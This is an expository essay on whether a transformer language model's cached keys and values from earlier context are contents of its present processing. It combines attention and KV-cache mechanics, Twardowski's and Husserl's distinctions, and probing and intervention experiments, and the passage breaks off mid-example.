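# Whether a language model's stored earlier context can be a content of its present processing

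## What does a language model keep from earlier context, and what does it compute afresh?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Software picks one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Most current models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Many write out long reasoning before they answer, and each new word of that reasoning depends on the words before it.

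A transformer stores numerical states that it computed when it first processed the earlier text, and it uses them to write each new word instead of processing that text again. When the earlier text contains reasoning, the information in that reasoning may become part of what the model is now computing with. Or the model may only represent the reasoning as something said before, much as a reader can register that a page contains a proof without following the proof. Which description fits depends first on what the model stores and which parts of the network can access it.

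### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and each token has a position in the sequence. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics ...*, writes out the full computation for GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, 12 layers, and a vector of 768 numbers at each position. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) uses as its running example Llama-3-8B, an openly released Meta model that is closer to present practice. Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, 32 layers, and a vector of 4,096 numbers at each position.

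The first operation is a table look-up that turns each token into its vector. The vector then passes through the layers, and each layer has two parts, an attention step and a small feed-forward network usually known as an MLP. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on:

h′ = h + Attention(norm(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(norm(h′))

Here h is the vector at one position as it enters the layer, and "norm" is a rescaling. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named the running sum the residual stream and described it as a communication channel between layers. A layer reads from the stream through a linear map and writes to it by addition, and what it writes stays there unless a later layer removes it.

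After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the latest position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. A forward pass is one run through all the layers. The model's present processing consists of the activations it is computing at the latest position in the current forward pass.

The MLP processes each position separately, using the same weights for all of them. Only attention moves information between positions. So everything the model takes from its earlier text, apart from the identity of the latest token, reaches present processing through attention.

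### The attention step

At each position, a layer multiplies the normalised residual stream x by three learned matrices and obtains three vectors:

q = W_Q x,  k = W_K x,  v = W_V x

These are the query, the key and the value. The query determines what the position looks for, the key determines which queries an earlier position will match, and the value is what that earlier position passes on. For the current position, with query q, the layer computes a weight aⱼ for every position j up to and including the current one, and then a weighted sum:

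aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

output = Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ

The first line applies the softmax function to the scores q·k/√d, which makes the weights positive and makes them add up to one. If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the output is the sum of their values multiplied by these weights. Here d is the number of components in each query and key vector. Vaswani and colleagues divided by √d because the dot product of two random vectors with d components of unit variance has variance d. They suspected that large scores would push the softmax into a region where the gradients used in training almost vanish.

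A layer runs this calculation several times in parallel, in heads that each have their own matrices. A further matrix, W_O, maps the results back into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that two separate parts of each head determine where it takes information from and what it takes. Queries and keys determine the positions, while the product of W_O and W_V determines what the head takes from them and in what form it delivers it. The head delivers a linear transform of the earlier position's residual stream, which may already contain much more than the identity of its own token because earlier attention steps have written to it.

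### One generated token, step by step

Suppose Llama-3-8B has processed 1,000 tokens and has just generated the 1,001st. The model looks up the vector for the new token and passes it to layer 1, which computes a query, a key and a value for position 1,001. The software fetches the 1,000 keys and 1,000 values that layer 1 produced at the earlier positions and appends the new pair to them. The layer then computes the attention weights, forms the weighted sum of the values, adds the result to the residual stream and runs the MLP. Each later layer, up to layer 32, does the same with its own stored keys and values. The model then computes the probabilities for token 1,002 from layer 32's output.

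The stored keys and values form the cache, often called the KV cache. The cache and the tokens together make up the model's stored context. The step above adds one key and one value to the cache for each key-value head in each layer and leaves the old entries unchanged.

The model stores only keys and values because, as Tarasov and colleagues explain, the attention output at the current position depends on the keys and values of all earlier positions but on only one query, the current one. Earlier queries are not needed again, so the model discards them, along with the old attention weights and the intermediate activations of the MLPs (14,336 numbers per layer and position in Llama-3-8B). It also discards the residual stream, keeping only projections of it. In Llama-3-8B, the residual stream at each position has 4,096 numbers per layer, while the stored key and value together have 2,048.

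In a standard transformer, the last layer's output never enters the cache, as Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) observe in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*. Each layer forms its key and value from its input at that position, which *The Recurrent Transformer* (2026) singles out as the central structural point of the design. The last layer's key and value therefore come from the layer beneath. The last layer's output can influence later positions only through the token that the software chooses. If the model gave 40 per cent to one continuation and 35 per cent to another, the next step receives one of the two but not the percentages.

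### Prefill, decoding and the fixity of old entries

The model can process all of a prompt's tokens in a single parallel pass, because they are all available in advance. This phase, called prefill, fills the cache. During decoding, which follows, the model runs one forward pass per generated token, and each pass reads the whole cache and adds one position to it. Prefill is usually limited by arithmetic, while decoding is usually limited by the time it takes to fetch the cache from memory.

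During prefill the later tokens are present from the start, so a causal mask is needed to stop earlier positions from using them. The mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero.

So old entries never change. Pakniyat proves this by working up through the layers. Before the first layer, the vector at position i depends only on the token at i and the position number. In every layer, the normalisation and the MLP act on one position at a time, and masked attention at i mixes in only positions up to i. If adding a new token doesn't change the vectors at positions 1 to i going into a layer, it doesn't change them coming out, and the same holds for every layer above. A model that decodes from the cache therefore computes mathematically the same probabilities as one that reprocesses the whole text.

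The result implies that a model reading "bank" and only later "river" cannot go back and correct what it stored at "bank". That entry reflects only the text up to that point, so it stays ambiguous. The model can work out the right sense at "river" or any later position and store it there. The proof also holds regardless of who wrote the text, so a sentence the model generated and the same sentence pasted into the prompt by a user leave identical entries in the cache if the tokens before them are identical.

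### What a layer cannot reach

The cache holds keys and values from every layer, which may suggest that the whole of the model's past computation is open to it at every moment. It is not. Attention in layer 5 reads the entries of layer 5, and earlier positions formed those entries from what layers 1 to 4 had produced. Wang and colleagues write the set of states that can reach layer ℓ at position t as

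{(t′, ℓ′) : t′ < t, ℓ′ < ℓ}

that is, earlier positions, and at those positions only shallower layers. A result that first appears in the output of layer 20 at position 500 is available at position 501 from layer 21 upward. Layers 1 to 20 cannot get at it, although it has been sitting in memory since before they began to run.

*Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) describes two channels between positions. Attention carries information from shallower layers to deeper ones. Information returns to the shallower layers only through the chosen token, which is fed back in at the first layer. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a token can carry at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. A chain of dependent steps that stays inside the cache therefore cannot have more steps than the model has layers, however many positions the cache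 covers. The model can extend the chain only by writing a token, which then passes through all the layers from layer 1.

This limit can make a model fail at two-step questions, such as which currency people use in the country whose capital is Lima. The model first has to identify Peru and then look up Peru's currency. If it identifies Peru only in a deep layer, after the layers that could look up the currency, it fails to answer correctly. Biran and colleagues (2024), whose result Tirosh and colleagues cite, took the representation from a later layer in such failures and fed it back into an earlier one. This corrected up to 66 per cent of the failures, which indicates that in those cases the model had computed the intermediate result, but too late to use it.

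Tirosh and colleagues also tested the limit on a task designed to expose it. Given a starting arrangement of five objects and a series of rearrangements, the model must give the final arrangement, which is one of 120 possibilities. A two-layer transformer could handle up to 6 rearrangements but was at chance from 12 onward, even with eight times the standard training. A model of the same depth that passed its output distribution on to the next position, and learned to do so sequentially, solved every length in the training range, up to 16. The transformer's failure is expected in theory because, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve this task in a single pass for arbitrarily long series.

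Designers accept the restriction because it lets the hardware train on all positions of a text at once, since no layer has to wait for a deeper layer at an earlier position. The restriction brings no benefit during decoding, when the earlier positions have already been processed, and several groups in 2026 built models without it. Wang and colleagues feed the previous position's top-layer output back in at the bottom of the model. Their billion-parameter models match or approach standard ones trained on roughly 1.5 times as much text. In *Attention Latent Feedback*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) let every layer read the outputs of deeper layers at the previous position. This lowered prediction error by 0.022 to 0.024 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and in one of their models the improvement was equivalent to training on 1.38 times as much text.

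Xiong and colleagues also varied which layer supplied the feedback. Feedback worked best from a deep intermediate layer (the seventh of 8 blocks in one model and the eighth of 10 in another) rather than the final one. This is probably because the final layer specialises in choosing the next token, which the next position receives as input anyway. The gains were modest and the models had at most 4 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how much a large commercial model loses without this feedback. But they do indicate that deep states contain information that is useful to shallow layers and that those layers don't get from the token or ordinary attention.

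### How large the cache is, and why size is a poor guide

The memory that the cache needs per token is a product of five numbers. For Llama-3-8B they are 2 (one key and one value), 32 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 dimensions per head and 2 bytes per number:

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes = 128 KiB

Identifying a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits. The cache entry for the same token takes 1,048,576 bits, about 62,000 times as many. At a context of 131,072 tokens, the cache takes up 16 GiB, slightly more than the model's weights at the same precision.

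With fixed weights, the sequence of tokens determines every number in the cache, so there cannot be more distinct caches than distinct texts. In that strict sense, the cache holds no information about the context that the tokens lack, even though it is 62,000 times larger. It holds the information in an already processed form, and whether this makes it more than a record of the text is disputed.

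Experiments with smaller caches support the same conclusion. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) froze a model and trained a compact substitute for the cache of a long document by adjusting the keys and values directly. On demanding tests over documents of 100,000 tokens and more, the model performed as well with the substitute as with the full document in its context, using 38.6 times less memory. The substitute took a long optimisation to produce and could not come from a single reading of the document, so the saving does not show that 97 per cent of the ordinary cache is unnecessary. When Eyuboglu and colleagues trained the substitute only to predict the document's text, it memorised the document perfectly in 107 times less memory than the full cache, but did badly on questions that required anything other than recitation, which shows that stored states can contain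 a full text and still be of little use for reasoning about it.

### How current models vary the scheme

The cache takes up a lot of memory, and most recent changes to the transformer aim to shrink it. The mildest change lets several query heads share one key and one value, as in Llama-3-8B, which has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads. Another approach stores a single short vector per token and layer, from which the model reconstructs the keys and values of all heads. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) gives the size of this vector in DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, as 1,152 bytes per token and layer, compared with 65,536 for full keys and values. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a successor that no longer stores one entry per token. Some of its layers merge the entries of several neighbouring tokens into one vector, which serves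 as both key and value, and each query then attends only to the merged entries that score highest.

Sliding-window attention restricts a layer to the most recent positions. Older text can still affect the layer indirectly, through positions in between that took in information from it in a lower layer. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer model that uses such windows in its first two layers and compressed entries in the rest.

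Recurrent layers depart furthest from the standard cache. They replace its growing list of keys and values with a fixed-size state that every new token updates. Designers usually combine them with a smaller number of full-attention layers. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) notes that in these combined designs, only the full-attention layers keep a cache that grows with the text. *Attention Editing* (2026) gives Kimi Linear as an example, and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Nemotron 3 Super are also built this way. No design has displaced the others. The survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found shared, compressed, sparse, windowed and recurrent schemes among eleven leading open-weight models as of 22 September 2026.

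None of these changes by itself lifts the ordering limit, but the recurrent layers do change how earlier context is stored. Fu, Liu and colleagues (*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, 2026) point out that an entry in the KV cache belongs to one position, whereas an entry in a recurrent state combines contributions from many tokens, and later updates can weaken or overwrite those contributions. In a full-attention layer, an experimenter can delete or replace what the model stored at one sentence without changing the other entries, but a recurrent layer has no separate entry for that sentence.

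## What is the difference between a content and an object of present processing?

Philosophers of mind distinguish a mental state's content, which is what the state contains, from its object, which is what the state is about. Researchers who study the internals of language models do not normally use this pair of terms. The definitions below adapt the terms to stored context.

Earlier information is a *content* of present processing if the current activations represent it and the current step uses it. An earlier stretch of text or computation is an *object* of present processing if the current activations represent it as something said or done before. Earlier text is a *mere influence* if it affects present processing without being a content or an object of it. A content need not be available for report and general reasoning, which is the kind of availability the global workspace account is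 about.

### One total in four cases

Suppose a model is adding up a bill. Earlier in its reasoning, it added 9 and 12 to get 21. One item, for 14, remains. Any of the following may happen next.

- (a) The model writes 35. Its current activations carry the number 21 and it adds 14 to it, but nothing in them marks 21 as the result of an earlier calculation. The total is a content, and the earlier calculation is not an object.
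- (b) The model writes that it has already worked out a total, but it cannot recover the number. The earlier calculation is an object, and the total is not a content.
- (c) The model writes that it got 21 earlier. It needs both the number and a representation of the calculation as past, so the total is a content and the calculation is an object.
- (d) The earlier passage was chatty, and the model carries on in a chatty tone without using or mentioning the total. The passage has a mere influence.

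Case (b) could occur because an attention head need not retrieve everything stored at an earlier position. It could retrieve the information that a result is stored there without retrieving the result itself.

Each label applies to a particular piece of information. In case (b), the model uses the information from the earlier passage that a total exists, and that information is a content even though the total itself is not. In case (d), the current activations may well represent the informal register and use it to choose words. If so, the register is a content, and the influence is "mere" only with respect to the total.

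If the total is in the cache but no head fetches it, it is neither a content nor an object. The model may also have computed 35 at an earlier position, as soon as it had all the numbers, so that the current step only fetches 35. Then 21 was a content of the earlier step but is not a content of the current one, although the answer still depends on it.

### Twardowski's distinction

The terms come from Kazimierz Twardowski, a Polish philosopher who published *On the Content and Object of Presentations* in 1894. He used "presentation" for the act of having something before the mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kazimierz Twardowski*, the object is what the act presents, and the content is that through which the act presents it. For example, thinking of Salzburg as the Roman town of Juvavum and thinking of it as Mozart's birthplace are two presentations with the same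 object but different contents.

Twardowski needed the distinction to explain how someone can correctly deny that a thing exists. A person who judges that the aether does not exist has something in mind, and that something certainly exists. If it were also the thing the person rejects, the judgment would be false. Twardowski held that the content exists in the mind, while the object, a substance filling space, does not exist. He blamed the confusion between the two on the word "presented", which is ambiguous in the same way as "painted" in "a painted landscape". That phrase can refer to countryside that somebody has painted or to the painting itself.

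He also allowed the content of one presentation to become the object of another, which happens whenever people describe their own thoughts. This is the closest parallel to a model that represents its earlier reasoning. Cases (b) and (c) differ in the same way as the two thoughts about Salzburg. Both cases are directed at the same earlier calculation, but the content includes the number only in (c).

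The usage here departs from Twardowski's on one point. He held that every presentation has both a content and an object, and by that standard case (a) also has an object, the bill. Here, "content only" means that the earlier calculation is not the object. In *§45 Presentational content* of his *Logical Investigations* (1900–01), Husserl objected that Twardowski's division was too coarse because several different things can count as the content of a presentation. The content defined above is one of them, the information that a state carries and that the current step uses.

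### Retaining a note and recalling it

Edmund Husserl asked how anyone can hear a melody when only one note sounds at a time. He answered that each moment of hearing has three components: a primal impression of the current note, a retention of the notes just gone, and a protention, or expectation of what comes next, which may be quite vague. *Mapping Husserlian phenomenology onto active inference* (2022) describes retention as the "still living" preservation of past contents in present consciousness.

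Recollection differs from retention. A person who remembers a concert from last spring performs a new act directed at something absent, whereas a retained note is still part of the melody the person is hearing. *What Retention Is and Is Not* adds that recollection depends on retention, because a melody replayed in memory has the same structure as one heard in the hall, and each remembered note has to connect with the remembered notes before it.

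Retention resembles case (a) because the earlier item contributes to a present act that is about something else. Recollection resembles case (c). The likeness is limited because Husserl held that retention presents a note *as* just past, while the 21 in case (a) need not carry any mark of its origin. He was also describing experience, and the definitions here don't imply that a language model has experience.

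Later philosophers disagree about whether Husserl's explanation works. Kelly (2004), in *The Puzzle of Temporal Experience*, gives the example of a soprano who holds a high C for so long that the audience seems to hear how long it has lasted, although only the current sound reaches their ears at each moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) describes two main accounts of such experiences. On the retentional account, each episode of consciousness is momentary or nearly so, but its contents represent a longer stretch of time. On the extensional account, the episode itself lasts as long as the stretch it takes in, and the earlier notes are literally parts of it. Kelly criticizes both. He thinks the theory that we have direct contact with an extended window of time makes no sense, and that the retention theory is correct but incomplete, because it does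 not explain how a retention makes something sound as though it has been going on.

The choice between these accounts also arises for language models. Present processing is limited to one forward pass, so the question about stored context is the retentional one of what a brief state carries from earlier steps. If the unit were instead a run of several hundred passes, the question would be extensional. The earlier reasoning would then be part of the processing by definition, and the question would no longer be interesting, even though nothing about the model had changed.

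The narrower unit also fits how a transformer works. Geoff Lee, who defends a broadly retentional view, argues that information about what a person has just perceived must be present in later brain states to play any role in cognition. It is controversial whether brains work only in this way. The corresponding claim is true of a standard transformer, because earlier information can affect the next token only by reaching the activations of the current pass.

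### Why a trace of the past is not enough

*Husserl, the Brain and Cognitive Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts a dispute among researchers who looked for retention in neural networks. The dispute shows what a definition of content has to exclude. Francisco Varela and Tim van Gelder proposed that a network retains its past simply by being in a state it would not have reached without that past. In van Gelder's example, the state of a network that is learning to recognise a sound depends on how the sound has unfolded so far. Varela stressed that such a state does not represent the past at all.

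Rick Grush replied that on this analysis "every physical system in the universe would exhibit Husserlian retention". The present state of a dented car door, for example, also results from its past. In the terms used here, Varela and van Gelder had described mere influence.

Dan Lloyd set a stricter requirement, that the earlier state be recoverable from the present one. He trained a small recurrent network on beeps that were always followed by a "boop" after a fixed interval. He then trained a second network to read the first one's internal units, and it recovered the current input, the next output and, less accurately, the earlier states. This is better evidence, but it shows only that an outside observer can extract the record, not how much of it the first network used.

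### Conditions a researcher can check

Philosophers who write about neural networks have proposed tests that close this gap. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for a set of activations to represent a property: the activations carry information about the property, the system uses that information in its task, and the activations can in principle misrepresent the property. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, find that theories of representation have converged on requiring information and use. This work yields three conditions for the total in the example to be a content.

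1. **Information.** The total can be decoded from the current activations.
2. **Use.** Removing the total from those activations, and leaving the rest alone, damages the current step in the way one would expect from the loss of a total.
3. **Matching change.** Replacing the total with a different one changes the output to fit the new total.

For the information condition, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the total from the activations, and test it on problems it has not seen. Harding connects the probe's success to mutual information, which measures how much the activations h reduce uncertainty about the total Z:

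I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) ≥ H(Z) − L

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the total before anyone looks at the activations, H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, and L is the probe's expected loss, which cannot be smaller than H(Z | h). If the total is equally likely to be any of 16 numbers, H(Z) is 4 bits, so an expected loss of 1 bit means that the activations carry at least 3 bits about the total. A single vector from one conversation has no mutual information with anything, because the measure applies only across many runs with different totals. A claim about the 21 in one bill therefore depends on how the model processes other bills.

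The use condition includes the phrase "in the way one would expect" because almost any damage to a network makes its output worse. Harding quotes a referee's example of a model continuing "the man with the children", which assigns 99 per cent probability to "is" and 1 per cent to "are". If erasing grammatical number moves both to 50 per cent, the model was using number. If the model switches to 99 per cent "was", the intervention has disturbed something else. In the bill example, erasing the total should spread the model's probability over many possible sums, not make it change language or stop adding.

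Matching change is the most demanding of the three conditions. If an experimenter replaces 21 with 24, the model should write 38. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment with this structure on Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on transcripts of moves in the game Othello. Researchers decoded the state of the board from the model's activations, then flipped the representation of one square, and the model's next moves became legal for the altered board. Later work suggests that the model relies on a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules, so meeting the condition does not show that a model has a single coherent representation of its subject.

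The same conditions serve for an object, with different information in the place of the total. The activations must carry the information that a calculation took place earlier, the step must use it, and changing it must change what the model writes about its past. The four cases then come apart under two interventions:

| Case | Replace 21 with 24 in the current activations | Remove the representation of the calculation as past |
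|---|---|---|
| (a) Uses 21 in the next sum | Writes 38 instead of 35 | Nothing to remove; still writes 35 |
| (b) Registers that there was a total | No total to replace | Stops mentioning an earlier total |
| (c) Writes that it got 21 earlier | Writes that it got 24 earlier | Stops attributing the number to earlier work |
| (d) Carries on in a chatty tone | No change, even if a probe can decode 21 | Nothing to remove; tone unchanged |

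### Is "content" a courtesy word for influence?

A sceptic may accept all these experiments but argue that they reveal only causes and effects inside a network, and don't justify calling any of those causes a content. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, takes a version of this objection from the philosopher William Ramsey, who observed that machine-learning researchers apply the word "representation" to practically any causal intermediary between input and output. The objection is that the word, used so widely, explains nothing.

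Yetman replies by specifying which causes qualify. The owner of a map of Toronto can navigate by it or soak up spilled milk with it, but only the navigation depends on what the map shows about the streets. The map also carries information about the ink available at the factory, but it does not represent the ink, because nothing the owner does relates to that. Similarly, the total in case (a) and the chatty passage in case (d) are both causes of what the model writes, but in (a) the effect varies with the value of the total. Changing 21 to 24 should give 38, and changing it to 30 should give 44. If the next task were to halve the total instead, the same replacements should give 12 and 15. We could not predict any of these results from knowing only that the earlier passage influences the output.

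Yetman does not require the behaviour to succeed. Someone who always holds the map upside down gets lost in a consistent way and still has a map. A model that reliably adds 15 when it should add 14 would also have the total as a content. This is why the matching-change condition requires an output that fits the new total under whatever procedure the model follows.

The sceptic is right that this describes a more orderly kind of causal influence, since content in the sense defined here is a kind of influence, but content can also be wrong. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with a frog whose neural state responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "fly or bee" and can never be wrong. Philosophers usually avoid this result by appealing to function, so that the state represents what it is supposed to detect. In a language model, training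 can supply that function by selecting states for their role in a task. Training did not select for the number 21 in this bill, but it could have selected for a mechanism that carries running totals forward, and that mechanism fails if it delivers 27.

Such a failure can be tested for. Suppose the text gives 21, the model writes 41, and the probe decodes 27 from the activations. If changing the activations to encode 21 makes the model write 35, the model probably misrepresented the total. Millière and Buckner caution that this diagnosis presupposes a theory of function and cannot replace one, because interventions alone do not distinguish a wrong representation from a cause that merely had an unwanted effect.

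Function may also leave the content partly undetermined. The state that carries 21 might represent the running total or just the last number in the text. Experimenters can test which it represents by using bills in which the two differ. But Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which of two properties the activations represent if the two always occur together in the training data and no intervention can separate them.

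Some philosophers reserve "representation" for conscious, deliberate uses such as planning and imagination. By that much stricter standard, the total in case (a) is not a content of anything. Someone who holds this view needs another word for what the model does with the 21, but would still find that replacing the 21 changes the sum in (a) and nothing in (d).

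## Is the cache only a faster way of rereading the text?

Engineers introduced the cache to save time, and a model that runs without one produces the same text more slowly. On one view, the record view, this shows that only the text persists from one step to the next and that the cache is a quick way of rereading it. On another, the state view, the cache holds results of earlier computation that later steps use directly. Supporters of the two views can agree on every detail of the mechanism. But if the record view is right, earlier reasoning can enter present processing only as text that the model rereads.

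### The case for the record view

Suppose a user leaves a long conversation and returns a week later. A cache can take up gigabytes, so the service has probably deleted it and kept only the text. The service rebuilds the cache by running the text through the model again, and the conversation continues as before. Because the tokens determine the whole cache, deleting it lost no information that could affect the next word.

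*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) tests the related claim that software can drop the keys and values because it can recompute them from the residual stream. In six models from four families, the reconstruction had zero error, and the models produced the same output tokens without the cache. This supports the record view less than it seems to, because the method still stores one vector per token and rebuilds the keys and values from those vectors on demand, replacing one kind of stored numerical state with another.

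A more literal objection is that recomputation is not quite exact on real hardware. Models often run on 16-bit numbers, for which the order of addition can change the result. For example, (2,048 + 1) + 1 gives 2,048, because the format cannot represent 2,049, while 2,048 + (1 + 1) gives 2,050. Runs with and without a cache add the same numbers in different orders. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) reports that these differences are large enough to change which tokens a model writes. With 32-bit numbers, the differences shrank by eight orders of magnitude and no token changed. This objection does not refute the record view, because a rounding error carries nothing over from the model's earlier reasoning.

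### The case for the state view

In control theory, the state of a system is whatever suffices, together with the next input, to determine what the system does next. Anyone who knows the state can ignore the rest of the history. Pakniyat proves that the cache meets this definition. If Xₙ is the cache after n tokens and w is the next token, then

Xₙ₊₁ = φ(Xₙ, w)

z = η(Xₙ, w)

where φ appends the new keys and values, and z is the list of scores for the token after w. The earlier text does not appear in either equation. The record view rests on the fact that a service can delete the cache and keep the text, but it could equally delete the text and keep the cache, and the model would continue in the same way.

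The definition does not settle which view is right, however, because the text meets it too. Pakniyat also proves that the probability of each possible next context depends only on the current sequence of tokens. Comparing how much information the text and the hidden states contain does not help either. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different prompts lead to different hidden states, so the text and the states determine each other. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the proof depends on conditions that all hold for GPT-2.

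A better argument for the state view is that a decoding step uses only the latest token and the cache, not the text of the earlier tokens. Editing the cache could therefore change the next word even if the saved text stayed the same, while editing only the saved text would not.

### What recomputation recreates

A supporter of the record view can answer that the cache has this role only because engineers chose to keep it, and that a model without one would have to go back to the text. That is true, but "rereading" is a misleading name for what such a model does. To produce the next word, it runs every layer at every position, which rebuilds every key and value the cache would have held. The latest position then draws on them through attention exactly as before. The fact that the earlier results can be recomputed therefore doesn't show that the latest position can do without them.

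The latest position could not easily produce those results by itself, because it has only a single vector, whereas a full rerun also computes at every earlier position. In the bill example, someone who can do only one more addition can finish from 21 and 14, but not from 9, 12 and 14, even though both lists determine the total.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a measure that captures this difference. Ordinary mutual information takes no account of how hard a calculation is, and processing data can never increase it. Their measure is relative to a set V of predictors that the observer is able to run:

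I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X)

Here H_V(Z | X) is the lowest expected loss any predictor in V achieves when predicting Z from X, and H_V(Z) is the lowest achieved without X. If V contains only predictors that perform a single addition, the list 21 and 14 has more usable information about the total than the list 9, 12 and 14. Computation can therefore create usable information. Although the cache adds no information to the tokens and weights, it can greatly increase the information that one further step can use.

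Some software saves memory by deleting, or "evicting", cache entries during a conversation. According to *AbridgeKV* (2026), a model that needs an evicted result tends to work it out again, and its answers get longer. Eviction rules that kept a quarter of the entries for each completed block of reasoning lowered accuracy by 7 to 20 points. The model can often redo the lost work, but it does so by writing extra tokens that the stored result had made unnecessary.

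### A conclusion the text does not state

The fact that the text determines the cache does not establish the record view either. A stored state can hold a conclusion that follows from the text but appears nowhere in it, just as a list of axioms determines its theorems even though most of them are not on the list.

In an example from Li (2026), *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, a prompt contained a rule that an agent may cancel an order only if its status is pending, and later gave the order's status. Changing the status from "pending" to "shipped" should change the decision from cancelling to refusing. Li replaced the keys and values at the status word with those for the new status and left all later entries unchanged. This had essentially no effect on Llama-3.1-8B's decision. Recomputing everything after the status word fully switched the decision to refusing. The model had evidently combined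 the rule with the status while processing the prompt and stored the outcome at later positions.

Those later entries might have just held copies of the word "pending". To rule this out, Li kept the status the same and changed one word of the rule, so that the opposite decision became correct. Transferring the later entries from one prompt to the other produced the whole change in the decision, while transferring the entries at the altered word produced none of it. In another test, Li gave the model later entries that encoded the wrong decision, and the model followed them rather than the status in its prompt.

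The effect has limits. Li summarises the status word's own contribution as less than 1 per cent of the decision, but on Mistral-7B, replacing the word's entries alone produced about 14 per cent of the change. When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before deciding, replacing those entries was enough to change the decision completely. While reasoning, the model went back to the status word, much as the record view would lead one to expect. Whether a model goes back to the word therefore depends partly on whether it writes out its reasoning.

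### Hiding the text but keeping the states

While the whole text is available, the two views predict the same output, because the model can recompute every state from it. Their predictions differ once part of the text is gone. The remaining cache entries were computed when that part was still present, so they can differ from those the model would compute from the remaining text alone.

This is a problem when someone wants to remove information from a model's context. In *KVEraser*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed two sentences in a long document that gave different "magic numbers" for the same key, then tried to erase the first. Deleting the cache entries for that sentence did not reliably remove its influence, because the model had processed all the later text with the sentence in context. Exact erasure required recomputing the entries for all of that later text.

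Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used the same property in *MEMENTO*. They trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary, a "memento", after each one. In the training data, blocks averaged about 1,150 tokens and summaries 194. After each summary, the software deletes the block's entries from the cache, so the model can then attend only to the problem, the summaries and the current block. The summary's entries stay in the cache, and the model computed them while it could still attend to the block.

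To test whether this matters, Kontonis and colleagues ran one trained version of Qwen3-8B in two ways on AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. In the normal condition, the summaries kept their original cache entries. In the "restart" condition, the model still wrote each summary with the block in view, but the software then discarded the cache and recomputed it from the problem and the summaries alone. The restart kept each summary's wording and changed only its stored states. Accuracy fell from 66.1 to 50.8 per cent.

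The normal figure comes from 64 attempts per problem and the restart figure from 8. If we treat the attempts as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.4 points, so a gap of 15.3 points is very unlikely to be chance, although 30 problems are a narrow sample of mathematics. The wording is also identical only across each restart. Afterwards the model continues from different states, so it writes different reasoning and different later summaries. The 15 points therefore include errors that built up over a whole solution.

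In a second experiment, Kontonis and colleagues tested what the cache entries contain. They inserted a random five-digit passcode into one block of an existing solution and trained a probe to recover the digits from the cached states of the summaries, whose wording had nothing to do with the passcode. Guessing would get 10 per cent of the digits right.

- From the summary of the block with the passcode, the probe recovered 65 per cent of the digits in Qwen3-8B and 71 per cent in Qwen3-32B.
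- From the next summary, which the model wrote after the software had deleted that block, it recovered 27 and 23 per cent.
- From the summary before the block, it did no better than guessing, as it should, since the passcode had not yet appeared.

The digits in the next summary must have come through the summary in between. Each such transfer moves information to a deeper layer, which fits the finding that the fourth layer of Qwen3-8B held almost no trace of the passcode there and the last layer held the most. A four-layer model trained on artificial sequences showed the same pattern. The amount that leaked stayed roughly constant during training while the model's accuracy on the task rose from 77 to 95 per cent, so the leak seems to come from the architecture and not from anything the model learned.

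### Lost information or unfamiliar states?

The restart result has another possible explanation. In the last stage of its training, the model saw only summaries whose states it had computed with the block in view. Recomputed states were new to it, and unfamiliar input can disrupt a network even when that input contains everything the task requires. The passcode experiment doesn't rule this out, because the digits were irrelevant to the mathematics and a probe shows only that information is present. A direct test would be to train a second copy of the model on recomputed states and measure how much of the gap remained.

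*Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this point, using models that had no special training with hidden text. Each of its 600 cases gave the model some facts and then an update. In one case, the initial facts were that Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, and that Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. The update made Stanton the creator. The current question was who employs the creator now, and the historical question was who employed the creator according to the earlier facts. The software then hid the sentence that named Mignola as the creator.

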